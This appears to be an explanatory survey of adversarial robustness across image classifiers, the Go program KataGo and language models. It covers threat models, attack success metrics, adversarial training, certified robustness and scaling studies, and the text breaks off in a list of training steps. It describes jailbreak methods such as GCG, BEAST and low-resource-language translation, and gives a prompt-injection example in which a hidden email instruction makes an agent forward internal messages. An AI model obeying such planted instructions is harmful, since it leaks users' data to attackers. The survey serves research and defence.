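# Adversarial robustness as AI systems scale: how the threat and the safety requirements change

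## What adversarial inputs are and why the required level of robustness moves

Adversarial robustness is how well an AI system keeps behaving as intended when someone chooses its inputs, or part of its training data, to make it fail. Researchers first studied it at length in image classifiers. The same problem now occurs in chatbots and in agents, which are language models that read documents, run code and click through websites on a user's behalf. A system can only be called robust against a particular attacker with particular means.

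An adversarial input is one that somebody has chosen because it makes a model fail. For example, someone might slightly alter a stop sign so that an image classifier labels it a speed limit sign, while a human driver still reads it as a stop sign. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), lists this among the well-known failures in the field, along with altered images that made autonomous vehicles swerve into the opposite lane. A stop sign half covered in snow might fool the same classifier, but it would be an unusual input rather than an adversarial one, because nobody chose it to make the classifier fail.

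Attackers use text to manipulate chatbots. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) put 50 harmful requests to Llama 2-7B, a small open model from 2023, and used a second language model to judge which attempts succeeded. When they asked once in plain wording, no requests succeeded. When they tried five persuasive rewordings of each request, 11 of the 50 succeeded. When they sent the plain wording 100 times, 25 succeeded at least once. The model picks its words partly at random, so it may comply with a request that it refused on the first try.

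### The formal definition

Write f for the model, x for an ordinary input and y for the right output. A threat model is a statement of what the attacker wants, knows, can change and can spend. The part about what the attacker can change fixes, for every x, a set T(x) of inputs that may take its place. The adversarial input is the member of that set on which the model does worst:

x* = argmax { Loss(f(x′), y) : x′ ∈ T(x) }

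This is close to the definition in *Quantifying Perceptual Distortion of Adversarial Examples* (2019). Training reduces the loss, a measure of how far the output is from the right one, and an attack increases it. Attackers maximise loss rather than the number of errors because the loss changes gradually with the input, so they can work out which direction to move. The error count jumps from 0 to 1 where the label flips and is flat everywhere else. *The Space of Adversarial Strategies* (2022) therefore treats loss as a surrogate for lost accuracy.

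For images, T(x) is usually a small region around the original. *Amplifying Machine Learning Attacks Through Strategic Compositions* (2025) writes the altered image as x + δ, where the size of δ is at most ε under a chosen distance measure. On CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of tiny colour photographs, a typical rule lets each colour value change by up to 8 in either direction on a scale of 0 to 255. Each photograph has 3,072 of these values, with up to 17 permitted settings for each, so the region can contain roughly 17^3,072 images, far too many for any test set to cover.

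The small region is chosen more for convenience than for realism. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) sets out looser rules, under which the attacker may change anything that leaves the content intact, or may submit any input that a human would take for a real one. Someone typing to a chatbot has even more freedom, since the message needn't resemble anything an honest user would write. The formula still applies, but "error" is no longer obvious, because someone has to decide what counts as a harmful answer. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines a threat model for chatbots with three components: a criterion of success, a distribution of harmful goals, and the conditions under which the attacker works. Two robustness figures measure different things if any of these components differ.

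### What the attacker knows

White-box access means that the attacker has the model's parameters and can compute, for any input, which small change raises the loss fastest. Black-box access means that the attacker can only send inputs and read the outputs. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) further divides black-box access by whether the attacker sees the model's scores for every possible output or only the finished text. Keeping the parameters secret gives only limited protection, because models trained on similar data make similar mistakes, so an attacker can build an input on their own model and then try it on the target. Few real attackers have white-box access, but Vassilev and colleagues explain that testers who assume it do so to probe the worst case.

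An attacker can know the model without knowing its defences. A static attack stays the same for every defence and often comes from a published set. An adaptive attack is designed or tuned against the particular defence under test. Nasr and colleagues argue that defences should be judged by their performance against the strongest adaptive attacker, with no artificial cap on computing power. The main evidence for this view is their retest of twelve published defences.

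Developers look for weaknesses through red-teaming, which means authorised attempts to make a system fail. They can then change the model itself through adversarial training, in which they generate attacks against the model during training and train it on them. They can also add a safeguard classifier, a separate model or probe that checks inputs, outputs or internal activity and blocks what it flags.

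### Three kinds of attack on language models

In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and uses an input that gets the model to do what its developer has tried to prevent. A universal jailbreak is a single jailbreak that works on most harmful requests in a domain, though studies set the exact threshold differently. It reduces the effort per request, because the attacker can search for it once and then use it many times.

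In a prompt injection, a third party attacks the user by planting instructions in material the model reads. Anthropic gives an example in the system card, or safety report, that it issued with Claude Fable 5.1 in September 2026. An email contains hidden instructions to send the last month of internal messages to an outside address. When the user asks an agent to summarise the inbox, the agent reads the email and, if the attack works, forwards the messages. The attacker does not have to pick a target, since the same email can go to a thousand inboxes.

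In data poisoning, the attacker acts earlier, planting training examples that make the trained model misbehave. One possible result is a backdoor, hidden misbehaviour that appears only when a trigger chosen by the attacker is present. A backdoor attack requires access to the training data and later to the input. A tester who doesn't know the trigger could find the backdoor only by chance.

### Counting successes

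Attack success rate can mean either the share of attempts that succeed or the share of targets on which at least one attempt succeeds, and the two can differ widely within one experiment. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition with 8,648 successes in 272,000 attempts, or 3.2% per attempt. Jailbreak studies usually report the share of goals that the attacker reached, as Chouldechova and colleagues point out. In a test that Anthropic describes in the same system card, an automated attacker had 200 tries at each of 40 coding scenarios against the model Claude Opus 5. It succeeded on 2.68% of its tries and in 27 of the 40 scenarios, so the attack success rate was 2.68% per attempt and 67.5% per scenario.

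*The Great Pretender* (2026) uses a stricter count, in which an attack succeeds on a request only if every try works. This count is suited to judging how reliable an attack is. An attack with a 90% chance of working per try is almost certain to work at least once in ten tries, but has only a 35% chance of working all ten times.

An attack's measured success rate also depends on the judge, the method used to decide whether the attack worked. Nguyen and colleagues translated harmful requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. The attack succeeded in 96.0% of cases according to a judge that only checked for refusal phrases, but in 2.7% according to one that checked whether the reply was specific and convincing. The researchers read the 50 final replies from one model and found that 31 merely translated the request back into English.

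### Ordinary accuracy and the worst case

Ordinary accuracy is a model's average performance on the inputs it normally receives. Adversarial robustness is its average performance when each of those inputs is replaced by the member of its allowed set on which the model does worst. The two can differ greatly because the inputs that make a model fail may be so rare that a random sample almost never includes one, while an attacker needs to find only one.

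In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) trained language models of different sizes to tell favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones. They then appended a short string of optimised text to reviews that the models had classified correctly. The smallest model was right on about 86% of ordinary reviews and the largest on about 95%. The difference was much larger under attack, which flipped nearly all of the smallest model's correct answers but fewer than 20% of the largest model's.

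Rare failures also occur without a clever attacker when a model handles enough queries. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note that developers typically test on hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models handle billions a day. A failure triggered by one query in a million will probably not show up in testing, but it will happen thousands of times a day after release.

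### Three meanings of scale

"Scale" can mean model size (the number of parameters), training compute (the amount of calculation used to train the model), or the compute spent while answering, which grows when a model reasons at length before it replies. Developers can change these separately, for example by training a small model for longer or giving an unchanged model more compute per answer. A result about one is not evidence about the others, so papers that don't specify which kind of scaling they mean are hard to use.

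The attacker's compute is another separate quantity, and Howe and colleagues track it separately. The number of queries a model receives in use is also a separate quantity. Jones and colleagues call it "deployment scale", but "volume" is less confusing.

### Repeated attempts

If each try of an attack has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance that 100 tries all fail is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one success is about 63%. In general, the chance of at least one success in K independent tries, each with success rate p, is 1 − (1 − p)^K.

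| Success rate per try | 1 try | 100 tries | 10,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 63% | almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 9.5% | almost 100% |
| 0.01% | 0.01% | 1.0% | 63% |

To keep the chance of any success over K tries at or below q, the per-try success rate p must be no more than 1 − (1 − q)^(1/K), which is close to q/K for small q. A developer who accepts a 1% chance of a breach can allow a per-try rate of 1% if the attacker gets one try. The maximum allowable rate falls to about 0.01% for 100 tries and about 0.0001% for 10,000, even if the model is the same.

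The formula assumes that tries are independent, that p is the same every time, and that nobody stops the attacker partway. Real attacks depart from these assumptions, sometimes by a lot. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, strong attacks on that late-2025 model succeeded 4.7% of the time on one try, 33.6% within ten and 63% within a hundred. Starting from 4.7% per try, the formula gives 38% within ten tries, which is fairly close to the measured rate, and 99% within a hundred, which is far too high.

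The likely reason is that 4.7% is an average over requests of very different difficulty, some of which succeed within a few tries while others may never succeed. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) give each request its own success probability, drawn from a beta distribution (a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1). The share of requests still unbroken after N tries then shrinks in proportion to N^(−α), far more slowly than the exponential decay in the simple calculation. The exponent α is small when many requests have success probabilities close to zero. Using 100 tries per request, they predicted the success rate at 1,000 tries with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. A single-try success rate also can't establish which attack is more dangerous, because rankings can reverse with more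 tries. Against GPT-4.1-mini, they found that an attack that makes simple alterations to the text trailed a rival method on one try but had overtaken it by the fifteenth.

If an attacker learns from each failure, p rises and the simple sum comes out too low. A provider that notices the failures and closes the account reduces K. Anthropic says in its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 that repeated attempts raise the chance of detection. The formula best describes a persistent attacker who pursues one fixed request without interruption.

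### Harm per success

The second calculation accounts for the harm each successful attack does. If attackers make N attempts a year, each attempt succeeds with probability p and each success does harm H, the expected yearly harm is N × p × H. Keeping that harm within a tolerable level L requires p to be at most L/(N × H), so if H grows tenfold, the tolerable success rate falls to a tenth of what it was. In a hypothetical case with 1,000 attempts a year and a tolerance of $100,000, the highest acceptable success rate is 1% if each success does $10,000 of damage and 0.1% if each does $100,000. Vassilev and colleagues likewise assess risk by both the degree of threat and the severity of the outcome, and they don't recommend a tolerable level because it depends so much on the use.

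This assumes that every success does the same harm, that harms add up, and that N and L stay the same. The assumption about N is the weakest, since a bigger prize should draw more attackers, and then a tenfold cut isn't enough. Overlap between successes has the opposite effect, because a second leak of the same document adds little harm to the first. For harms so grave that a single success is unacceptable, the quantity to limit is the probability of any success rather than the expected harm. The earlier calculation for repeated attempts gives that probability.

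### What moves a requirement

The required level of robustness changes with what the model can do, what it is connected to and what attackers can spend. The next nine cases test each of these factors.

A model's ability affects the required robustness mainly through H. Jailbreaking a model with little dangerous knowledge does little harm, but Howe and colleagues are considering future models that could help with biological weapons. Anthropic already changes its requirements as its models become more capable. It is tightening the security conditions for outside testers, who must now keep the company's blocking classifiers switched on.

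Connections also raise H, because an agent with access to a mailbox can leak the emails in it. They can also change p. VentureBeat, reporting on the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, says that none of 200 prompt-injection attempts succeeded in a constrained coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface with extended reasoning and no added safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time.

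Attackers who spend more can make better attempts as well as more of them. The makers of the automated attacker that succeeded on 2.68% of its tries against Claude Opus 5 trained a successor for longer and on a more varied set of attacks. Anthropic reports that the successor succeeded 90.93% of the time against the same model, on the same 40 scenarios and with the same 200 tries at each. The company calls this a highly permissive threat model because the attacker had trained on the test scenarios, but the earlier attacker had too, so that doesn't explain the increase. The figure also doesn't describe Opus 5 alone, because a safety classifier could pass requests to an older model.

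## Image classifiers and Go programs: robustness before language models

In the decade before chatbots came into wide use, researchers studied adversarial inputs mainly in image classifiers. Their results date from 2013 to 2024 and concern models that are tiny by 2026 standards, but they are still among the most exact in the field because researchers could specify precisely what an attacker may change in an image. The board game Go is a second early case. The program under attack was already far stronger than any human player, which makes it a good test of whether great ability brings robustness.

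### Small changes to images

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They searched for the smallest change to an image that would make a network give it a wrong label of their choice, and they succeeded with every image and network they tried. AlexNet, a well-known classifier of the time, labelled a series of ordinary photographs "ostrich" after changes that a viewer could hardly see.

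Random changes to an image do far less damage than optimised ones. A classifier still got 51% of handwritten digits right after so much random noise was added that people could hardly read them. Optimised changes about a sixteenth as large brought accuracy down to 0%. The damaging inputs are therefore very rare among the images near the original. Some also fool other networks. Digits altered to fool one network caused a smaller one to err 20.3% of the time, while larger random noise caused it no errors.

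Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, offered an explanation that starts from the simplest kind of classifier, which multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose the input has n values, the weights have average size m, and the attacker shifts every value by ε in whichever direction raises the sum. The sum then moves by ε × m × n. No single value has moved by more than ε, but the total effect grows with n, and even a tiny colour photograph has thousands of values. Neural networks are not linear overall, but the usual designs are close enough to linear over short distances for the same trick to work:

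δ = ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

Here L is the loss, θ is the set of model parameters, and the gradient ∇ₓ L measures how the loss changes with each input value. This "fast gradient sign method" needs only one gradient calculation per image. On handwritten digits, it made a network misclassify 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6% in the wrong answers.

An attack that took little computation also made adversarial training practical. Goodfellow and colleagues enlarged the network and gave equal weight in training to ordinary digits and freshly attacked ones, which cut the error rate under attack from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size left the error rate at 86% or more. But they tested the model with the same one-step attack they had used to train it, and a stronger attack might have fooled it much more often.

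### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the attacker and the developer into one formula:

min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over δ ∈ S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

S is the set of changes the attacker may make, and E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ is the average over images x with correct labels y. The inner maximisation is the attack defined earlier, which searches for the worst permitted change to each image. The outer minimisation is training, which searches for the parameters that minimise the average worst-case loss.

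In practice the two alternate. For the inner step, Mądry and colleagues used projected gradient descent (PGD), which despite its name climbs towards a higher loss. It starts from a random point in the permitted region and repeats this update:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)) )

Each step of the attack shifts every colour value by α in the direction that raises the loss. The operation Π then moves any value that has left the permitted region back to its edge. On CIFAR-10, the training attack took seven steps of size 2 and could change each value by at most 8 in total. For the outer step, the developer holds the altered images fixed and adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on them, as in ordinary training. The altered images targeted the old parameters, so the next round of training needs new altered images.

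Danskin's theorem, a classical result, implies that this back-and-forth reduces the worst-case loss if the loss is smooth and the inner step finds the true maximum. Neither condition quite holds for real networks, but the loss under attack still fell steadily in the experiments.

If the loss were low at the true maximum for every image, no permitted change could fool the model. But PGD might miss that maximum. To check, the researchers attacked individual images from 100,000 random starting points each, and nearly all the runs ended at similar loss values. That is decent evidence that gradient-based attacks won't find much worse inputs, but not proof. An attack can only establish an upper limit on a model's robustness, because a better attack may exist.

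Accuracy falls as the attack gets stronger. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model correctly classified 87.3% of ordinary images, 56.1% under the one-step attack, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. Adversarial training also reduced accuracy on ordinary images, which was 95.2% for the same network without it.

Model size affected robustness from the start. Small networks that could learn the ordinary task gave every image the same label when trained adversarially. Mądry and colleagues explain that an ordinary classifier only has to draw a boundary between points, while a robust one has to keep the boundary outside a box around each point, which takes a more complicated curve. Larger networks reached a lower loss under attack. The researchers called the CIFAR-10 result "far from satisfactory" but concluded that "secure neural networks are within reach".

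### Defences that failed against adaptive attacks

Adversarial training takes a lot of computation because each training step includes a whole attack. Many researchers proposed other defences, but most of these seemed to work only until someone attacked them properly. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences that one leading machine-learning conference had accepted that year and circumvented seven of them. Those seven had denied attackers a useful gradient but had not removed the adversarial inputs.

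*Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, describes several kinds of defence that make standard gradient-based attacks fail, which a tester may mistake for robustness. Some include a step through which no gradient passes, such as rounding the input, but an attacker can replace that step with a smooth approximation. Others alter each input at random, so the gradient changes from run to run, but an attacker can average over many runs. Still others feed the output of one network pass into the next so many times that the gradient shrinks to almost nothing or becomes enormous.

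Designers responded by testing their own defences with adaptive attacks, but in 2020 Tramèr and colleagues found that many of these newer defences still fell to better attacks. A designer who can't break their own defence may lack skill at attacking it or may have stopped too early. Nasr and colleagues found the same pattern when they retested language-model defences in 2025.

The field's public leaderboard, RobustBench, ranks image models with AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that needs no tuning. AutoAttack computes new changes to the images for each model but uses the same method every time, so its scores are comparable. They too are upper limits on robustness.

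### Certified robustness

A certificate is a proof that no change within a stated set can alter the model's answer, whatever method the attacker uses. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, obtained one by changing how the classifier is used. Take any classifier f. Instead of running it once on the image x, run it on many copies of x with random noise added, and return the most common answer. The smoothed classifier g is

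g(x) = the class c that maximises P( f(x + ε) = c ), where ε ~ N(0, σ²I)

The noise ε follows a bell curve with spread σ, separately for each colour value. Let p_A be the probability of the most common answer and p_B that of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues proved that g gives the same answer for every image within distance R of x, where

R = (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) )

Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. Distance is the square root of the sum of squared changes in colour values, which are on a scale from 0 to 1. If σ is 0.5 and the noisy copies split 90% to 10%, R is about 0.64.

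The proof is easiest to follow with two classes. Moving the image by δ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ, and if δ is short compared with σ, the old and new clouds mostly overlap. The winning class's share of the copies drops most if the classifier's boundary is a flat surface at right angles to δ, so that the cloud moves straight towards it. In that case the share falls from p_A to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − |δ|/σ), which stays above one half as long as |δ| is less than σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

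The same worst case explains why the guarantee stops at R. For any change longer than R, some classifier with the same p_A and p_B gives a different smoothed answer. Knowing only those two probabilities is therefore enough to certify a ball of radius R around the image, but nothing larger. Slightly rotating a photograph or pasting a sticker on it can easily move it outside that ball, even if a person can still tell what it shows.

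The ball is also small. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the researchers certified correct answers for 49% of images at radius 0.5 and 12% at radius 3.0. Larger radii need more noise, which reduced ordinary accuracy from 67% to 44%. A 224-by-224-pixel colour image has about 150,000 values, and a radius of 1.0 allows a change of 8 (out of 255) in 1,000 of them. Changing all of them by 8, as the usual rule for CIFAR-10 would permit, moves the image a distance of about 12.

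Certifying one ImageNet photograph with smoothing took 100,000 noisy copies and 110 seconds, and the certificate had up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong because it was based on a sample. But smoothing requires no assumptions about the classifier's internals, so it works for a network of any size, whereas exact verification methods had not worked on networks with more than about 100,000 internal values.

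### What more compute bought

Mądry and colleagues had expected larger networks to do better, and later work tested how far that goes. Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, trained 320 models on CIFAR-10. They varied model size between 36 million and 266 million parameters, along with the number of attack steps, the length of training and the use of a million synthetic images. They then took the best model at each level of training compute and fitted a curve:

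accuracy under attack = C × (training compute)^0.01

With an exponent of 0.01, ten times the compute multiplies accuracy by about 1.02. A model at 60% would rise to about 61.4%.

That poor return applies to a particular set of training recipes. The best of the 320 models reached 60.14% under AutoAttack, when the published record was already 71%. Debenedetti and colleagues also couldn't reproduce an earlier result, getting 59.92% from a set-up whose inventors had reported 63.58%. Robustness improved much faster with compute when they added synthetic images, which suggests that many of their models had too little training data.

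Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, looked at data much more closely. They trained models of 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million synthetic images, from generators of differing quality. For perfect synthetic images, their main formula for the loss reduces to

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

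where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images. The first two terms shrink as the model and the dataset grow. E is what would remain with an infinite amount of both, so this formula allows for a plateau, which the earlier curve does not.

The fitted curves showed that previous record-holders had been too large for the amount of data they were trained on. With the same training compute as a 267-million-parameter record model, a 79-million-parameter model trained on more images scored about a point higher. A bigger run then set a new record of 73.71% under AutoAttack, with 93.68% ordinary accuracy. The curves level off near 90%, and Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end AI chips. Their record model used a little over 10²¹. The exact estimate deserves little trust because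 it extends a curve across almost nine orders of magnitude, but even if it were a thousand times too high, the target would still be out of reach for this method.

To find out why robustness would level off at 90%, three members of the team looked at the 2,629 attacked test images that the record model had got wrong. Assuming they would have got all the other images right, their average score on the full set of 10,000 would be 90.46%, close to the predicted plateau. In 727 cases the attack seemed to have spoiled the image. Some of these images no longer showed anything recognisable, and others clearly showed an object of the wrong class. So under the standard rule for CIFAR-10, a model is sometimes marked wrong for correctly classifying what the altered image shows.

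Spoiled images explain much of the plateau but not why the model scores below humans. Without them, the model's score rises to 79.49% and the human average to 96.46%, so the gap stays at about 17 points. The human figures are rough because only three people viewed the images, all of them authors. The attack also targeted the model's weaknesses rather than the viewers'.

The record has not changed since. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still lists Bartoldson and colleagues' model first on RobustBench for CIFAR-10, and the 98 models that *VanillaBench* (2026) takes from that ranking all date from 2024 or earlier. Progress may have become too expensive, or researchers may have moved on to language models. Ordinary accuracy on these tiny photographs is close to 100%, but the best robust model still misclassifies about a quarter of them under attack. Better average performance didn't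 close that gap. The limited progress came from training directly against attacks, with more data and compute.

### Beating a superhuman Go program

Lack of skill might explain why an image classifier that only matches human performance fails, but it can't explain failures in KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, capture groups of stones by surrounding them, and try to control more of the board. KataGo learned by playing against itself. Its neural network proposes moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search then explores how the game might continue. The amount of search is measured in "visits" per move.

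Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat the Go program KataGo. The attacker could make only legal moves. During training, it could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see the network's parameters, which stayed fixed. The first version exploited the rules for ending a game, and won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search by getting it to pass too early. Training this attacker took 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo. When the researchers barred KataGo from passing while a pass could still affect the result, the attacker lost all 1,000 games.

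Researchers trained a new attacker against the patched version of KataGo, and it found a more serious weakness. The attacker gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. For most of such a game KataGo estimates its chance of winning at over 99%, and the estimate often collapses only one move before the capture. With 4,096 visits per move, at which KataGo is much stronger than the best humans, the attacker won 97.3% of games against the unpatched program. Its win rate fell slowly as KataGo searched more. At 10 million visits, which can take over an hour per move on good consumer hardware, the attacker still won 72% of 50 games.

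The attacker beats KataGo but loses to amateurs. KataGo beats professionals, who would easily beat the attacker, so general skill at Go is a poor predictor of who wins this match-up. The weakness also changed as KataGo improved. The attack worked well on a version from about a quarter of the way through KataGo's training but poorly on a much earlier one, and an attack trained on the early version didn't transfer to the later ones.

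Finding the ring attack took about 14% of KataGo's training compute, but reusing it takes almost none. A Go expert on the research team learned it from game records and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in more than 90% of games without computer help. He could win even after giving the bot nine free stones, an advantage that would make a human professional practically certain to beat anyone. Other players have since used the attack against several other leading Go programs.

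### Three attempts at a repair

Go should be a favourable setting for building a defence, because the attacker has few options on each turn and the weakness is known and simple enough to explain to a beginner. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences by training new attackers against each.

KataGo's developer had already tried one of them. From December 2022, a small share of KataGo's practice games started from ring positions. The original attacker then stopped winning, but after further training, which took 8% of the compute used for the defence, it won 92% of games with a slight variant of the old strategy. One retrained attacker won 56% of games against the May 2024 version of KataGo even at 65,536 visits. Another used a strategy without a ring, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then can't legally recapture. It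 won 91% of games at 512 visits but did worse against deeper search.

The second defence extended the min-max idea over nine rounds. In each round, Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo against the latest attacker, then trained the attacker against the new KataGo. The final KataGo lost a few percent of its games to the attackers it had trained against. The next attacker in the series, trained with 26% as much compute as that KataGo, beat it 90% of the time.

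For the third defence, the researchers replaced the network's architecture. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, and its developer had suggested that this might be why it misjudges large rings. The researchers trained a new program on a vision transformer, a design without that restriction, until it played at the level of top humans. The original attacker won 2.5% of games against it without retraining and 78% after retraining.

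| Program | Win rate of existing attackers | Win rate of a newly trained attacker |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo in 2022, no defence | – | 97% (4,096 visits) |
| KataGo with practice on ring positions | 0% | 92% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | a few percent | 90% |
| Vision transformer program | 2.5% (512 visits) | 78% (65,536 visits) |

The amount of search differs between rows, so the table doesn't show which defences are stronger, and it makes the nine-round defence look worse than it was. An attacker that Tseng and colleagues trained separately, with less than 5% of the defended program's compute, won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. The undefended KataGo had lost nearly every game at 4,096 visits. The last attacker of the series did better against deep search, winning 42% of games at 65,536 visits.

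All the defences stopped a known attack with little compute, but they didn't generalise, even to other variants of the ring attack. Human players can hardly tell these variants apart and avoid them all with equal ease, but the network apparently had to learn each one separately. Tseng and colleagues ruled out the architecture as the cause and suspect self-play, since a program that meets only its own style of play has little reason to explore strange positions. They think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might still fix the problem, but the attacks are hard to find. In the nine-round experiment, training the attackers took 18 times as much compute as training the defender.

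Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. Even so, KataGo shows that a system can far exceed human ability on average and still lose reliably to a strategy that a beginner could beat. Its losses are also unambiguous failures, whereas an image classifier may not be wrong if the attack has changed the photograph so that its original label no longer fits.

### How far this carries over to text

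The image results apply most directly to language models that also accept pictures, since an attacker can make the same kind of small changes to those pictures. Even for these models, a result for one size of change may not hold for another. In *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025), a vision-language model with light adversarial training gained little robustness from extra compute at answer time when larger changes were permitted, but the benefit was notable once the experimenters cut the permitted change to 16 out of 255.

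The basic set-up doesn't work for text itself. An attacker can't change a word by a tiny amount, as they can a colour value, so the steps of PGD don't produce real sentences, and the inner maximisation becomes a search through discrete alternatives. A model also can't safely ignore small edits, because adding "not" to a sentence can reverse the right answer. And a certificate covering every change of up to three words wouldn't protect against a jailbreaker, who can write a new prompt from scratch.

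The image numbers therefore don't transfer to language models. The 90% plateau comes partly from a rule about colour values that has no counterpart in a chat. Howe and colleagues take the two scaling studies only as evidence that scale alone is not a full solution in computer vision, and they ran their own experiments on adversarial training for language models. The min-max formula and the need for adaptive attacks do carry over, because neither depends on which inputs are permitted.

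A Go game resembles a conversation more closely than image classification does, because the attacker makes a series of separate moves, sees each reply and can do anything the rules allow. The main difference between attacking a Go program and attacking a chatbot is access to the target. Wang and colleagues' attacker could practise indefinitely against a frozen copy of KataGo. The same is possible with a language model whose parameters are public, but the operator of a hosted chatbot can cut that practice short by closing accounts or updating the model.

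## A scaling study of language models

Howe and colleagues used language models with public parameters to measure how robustness changes as model size, adversarial training compute, and attacker compute grow. Earlier work had mostly tested attacks on a few model sizes with a fixed defence, so it couldn't show whether attackers or defenders gain more from extra compute.

### Models, tasks and attacks

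Most of the experiments used Pythia, a series of ten research models all trained on the same 300 billion tokens (words and word fragments) of public text, so differences between the models come mainly from size. The versions in the study had between 7.6 million and 11.6 billion parameters. The researchers also used Qwen2.5, a more capable series from the Chinese company Alibaba, with 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters. Its results are harder to interpret because its training data is secret and its models went through several further stages of training.

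Six of the seven tasks were binary classification. The models had to detect spam, tell favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones, and pick the more helpful or the more harmless of two conversations. In two artificial tasks, they had to decide whether two passwords matched and which of two words was longer. In the seventh task, Qwen2.5 chat models received harmful questions, and GPT-4o judged whether they had answered. In classification, a wrong label is an unambiguous failure. Even the smallest Pythia model did well on most of the classification tasks before any attack, so models could be compared across three orders of magnitude in size. An attack counted as successful only if the model had given the right answer beforehand.

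All three attacks add a short string to the text without changing the right answer. The simplest keeps trying new sets of ten random tokens until the model makes a mistake or the budget runs out. Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG) is a white-box attack that adapts gradient methods from image classification to text. It uses the gradient to find promising replacements for single tokens, tests a batch of them, keeps the best one and repeats. BEAST, a black-box attack, builds a string of 25 tokens one at a time and keeps the seven best partial strings at each step.

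### Size without safety training

Larger models were not reliably more robust. On film reviews, the GCG attack was far less successful against the largest Pythia model than against the smallest, but on spam it succeeded more often against a 6.7-billion-parameter model than against a 124-million-parameter one. Size made no difference in the word-length task. Among Qwen2.5 models, larger size seemed to help on film reviews and on judging harmlessness, but not on spam.

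Unlike the other models, the chat models became steadily more resistant to harmful questions as their size increased. Howe and colleagues think this is because the chat models had received safety training, and larger models learn more from each example in that training.

An older experiment supports this explanation. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022), 324 crowdworkers made nearly 39,000 attempts to get bad behaviour out of models with 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters. Models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards replies that people are likely to prefer, were harder to attack at larger sizes. Plain models and models prompted to be harmless showed no trend with size. A fourth type, which wrote sixteen draft replies and chose the least harmful, was the hardest to attack at every size, though often because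 it was evasive. Three sizes are too few to establish a trend precisely, but in both studies larger models were more reliably robust only after they had learned to refuse.

### What attackers gain from compute

Results were much more regular on the attacker's side. If p is the attack success rate and A the attacker's compute, the measurements roughly follow

p / (1 − p) = c × Aᵃ

where c and a are constants for a given model, task and attack. The left side is the odds of success. If a were 1, an attack with a 1% success rate would reach about 9% with ten times the compute and 50% with a hundred times. The success rate therefore rises smoothly, with no budget beyond which further compute stops helping.

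Larger Pythia models usually took more GCG steps to fool, while the number of steps hardly varied with size among the Qwen2.5 models. Attacking a larger model always takes more total operations, because every step involves running the model. To separate this effect from real resistance, Howe and colleagues also expressed the attacker's compute as a fraction of the compute used for the target's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from general text.

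Extrapolating from smooth curves like these is risky. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) examines a different attack, which tries many random variations of one request, with budgets of around 10,000 attempts. The attack's success rate did not follow a single power law. The fitted curves also depended on the few hardest requests in a set of only 400, so a larger set might have produced a different forecast.

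### Adversarial training with a growing pool

The defence in the study applies the min-max idea to text. It starts from a model that has learned the task from 20,000 ordinary examples, and an empty pool for attacked ones. Each round then has five steps:

1. Attack 200 of the ordinary examples, using the current model as the target.
2. Add the altered texts to the pool with their correct labels.
3. Draw 1,000 training examples, of which up to 800 come from the pool and the rest are ordinary.
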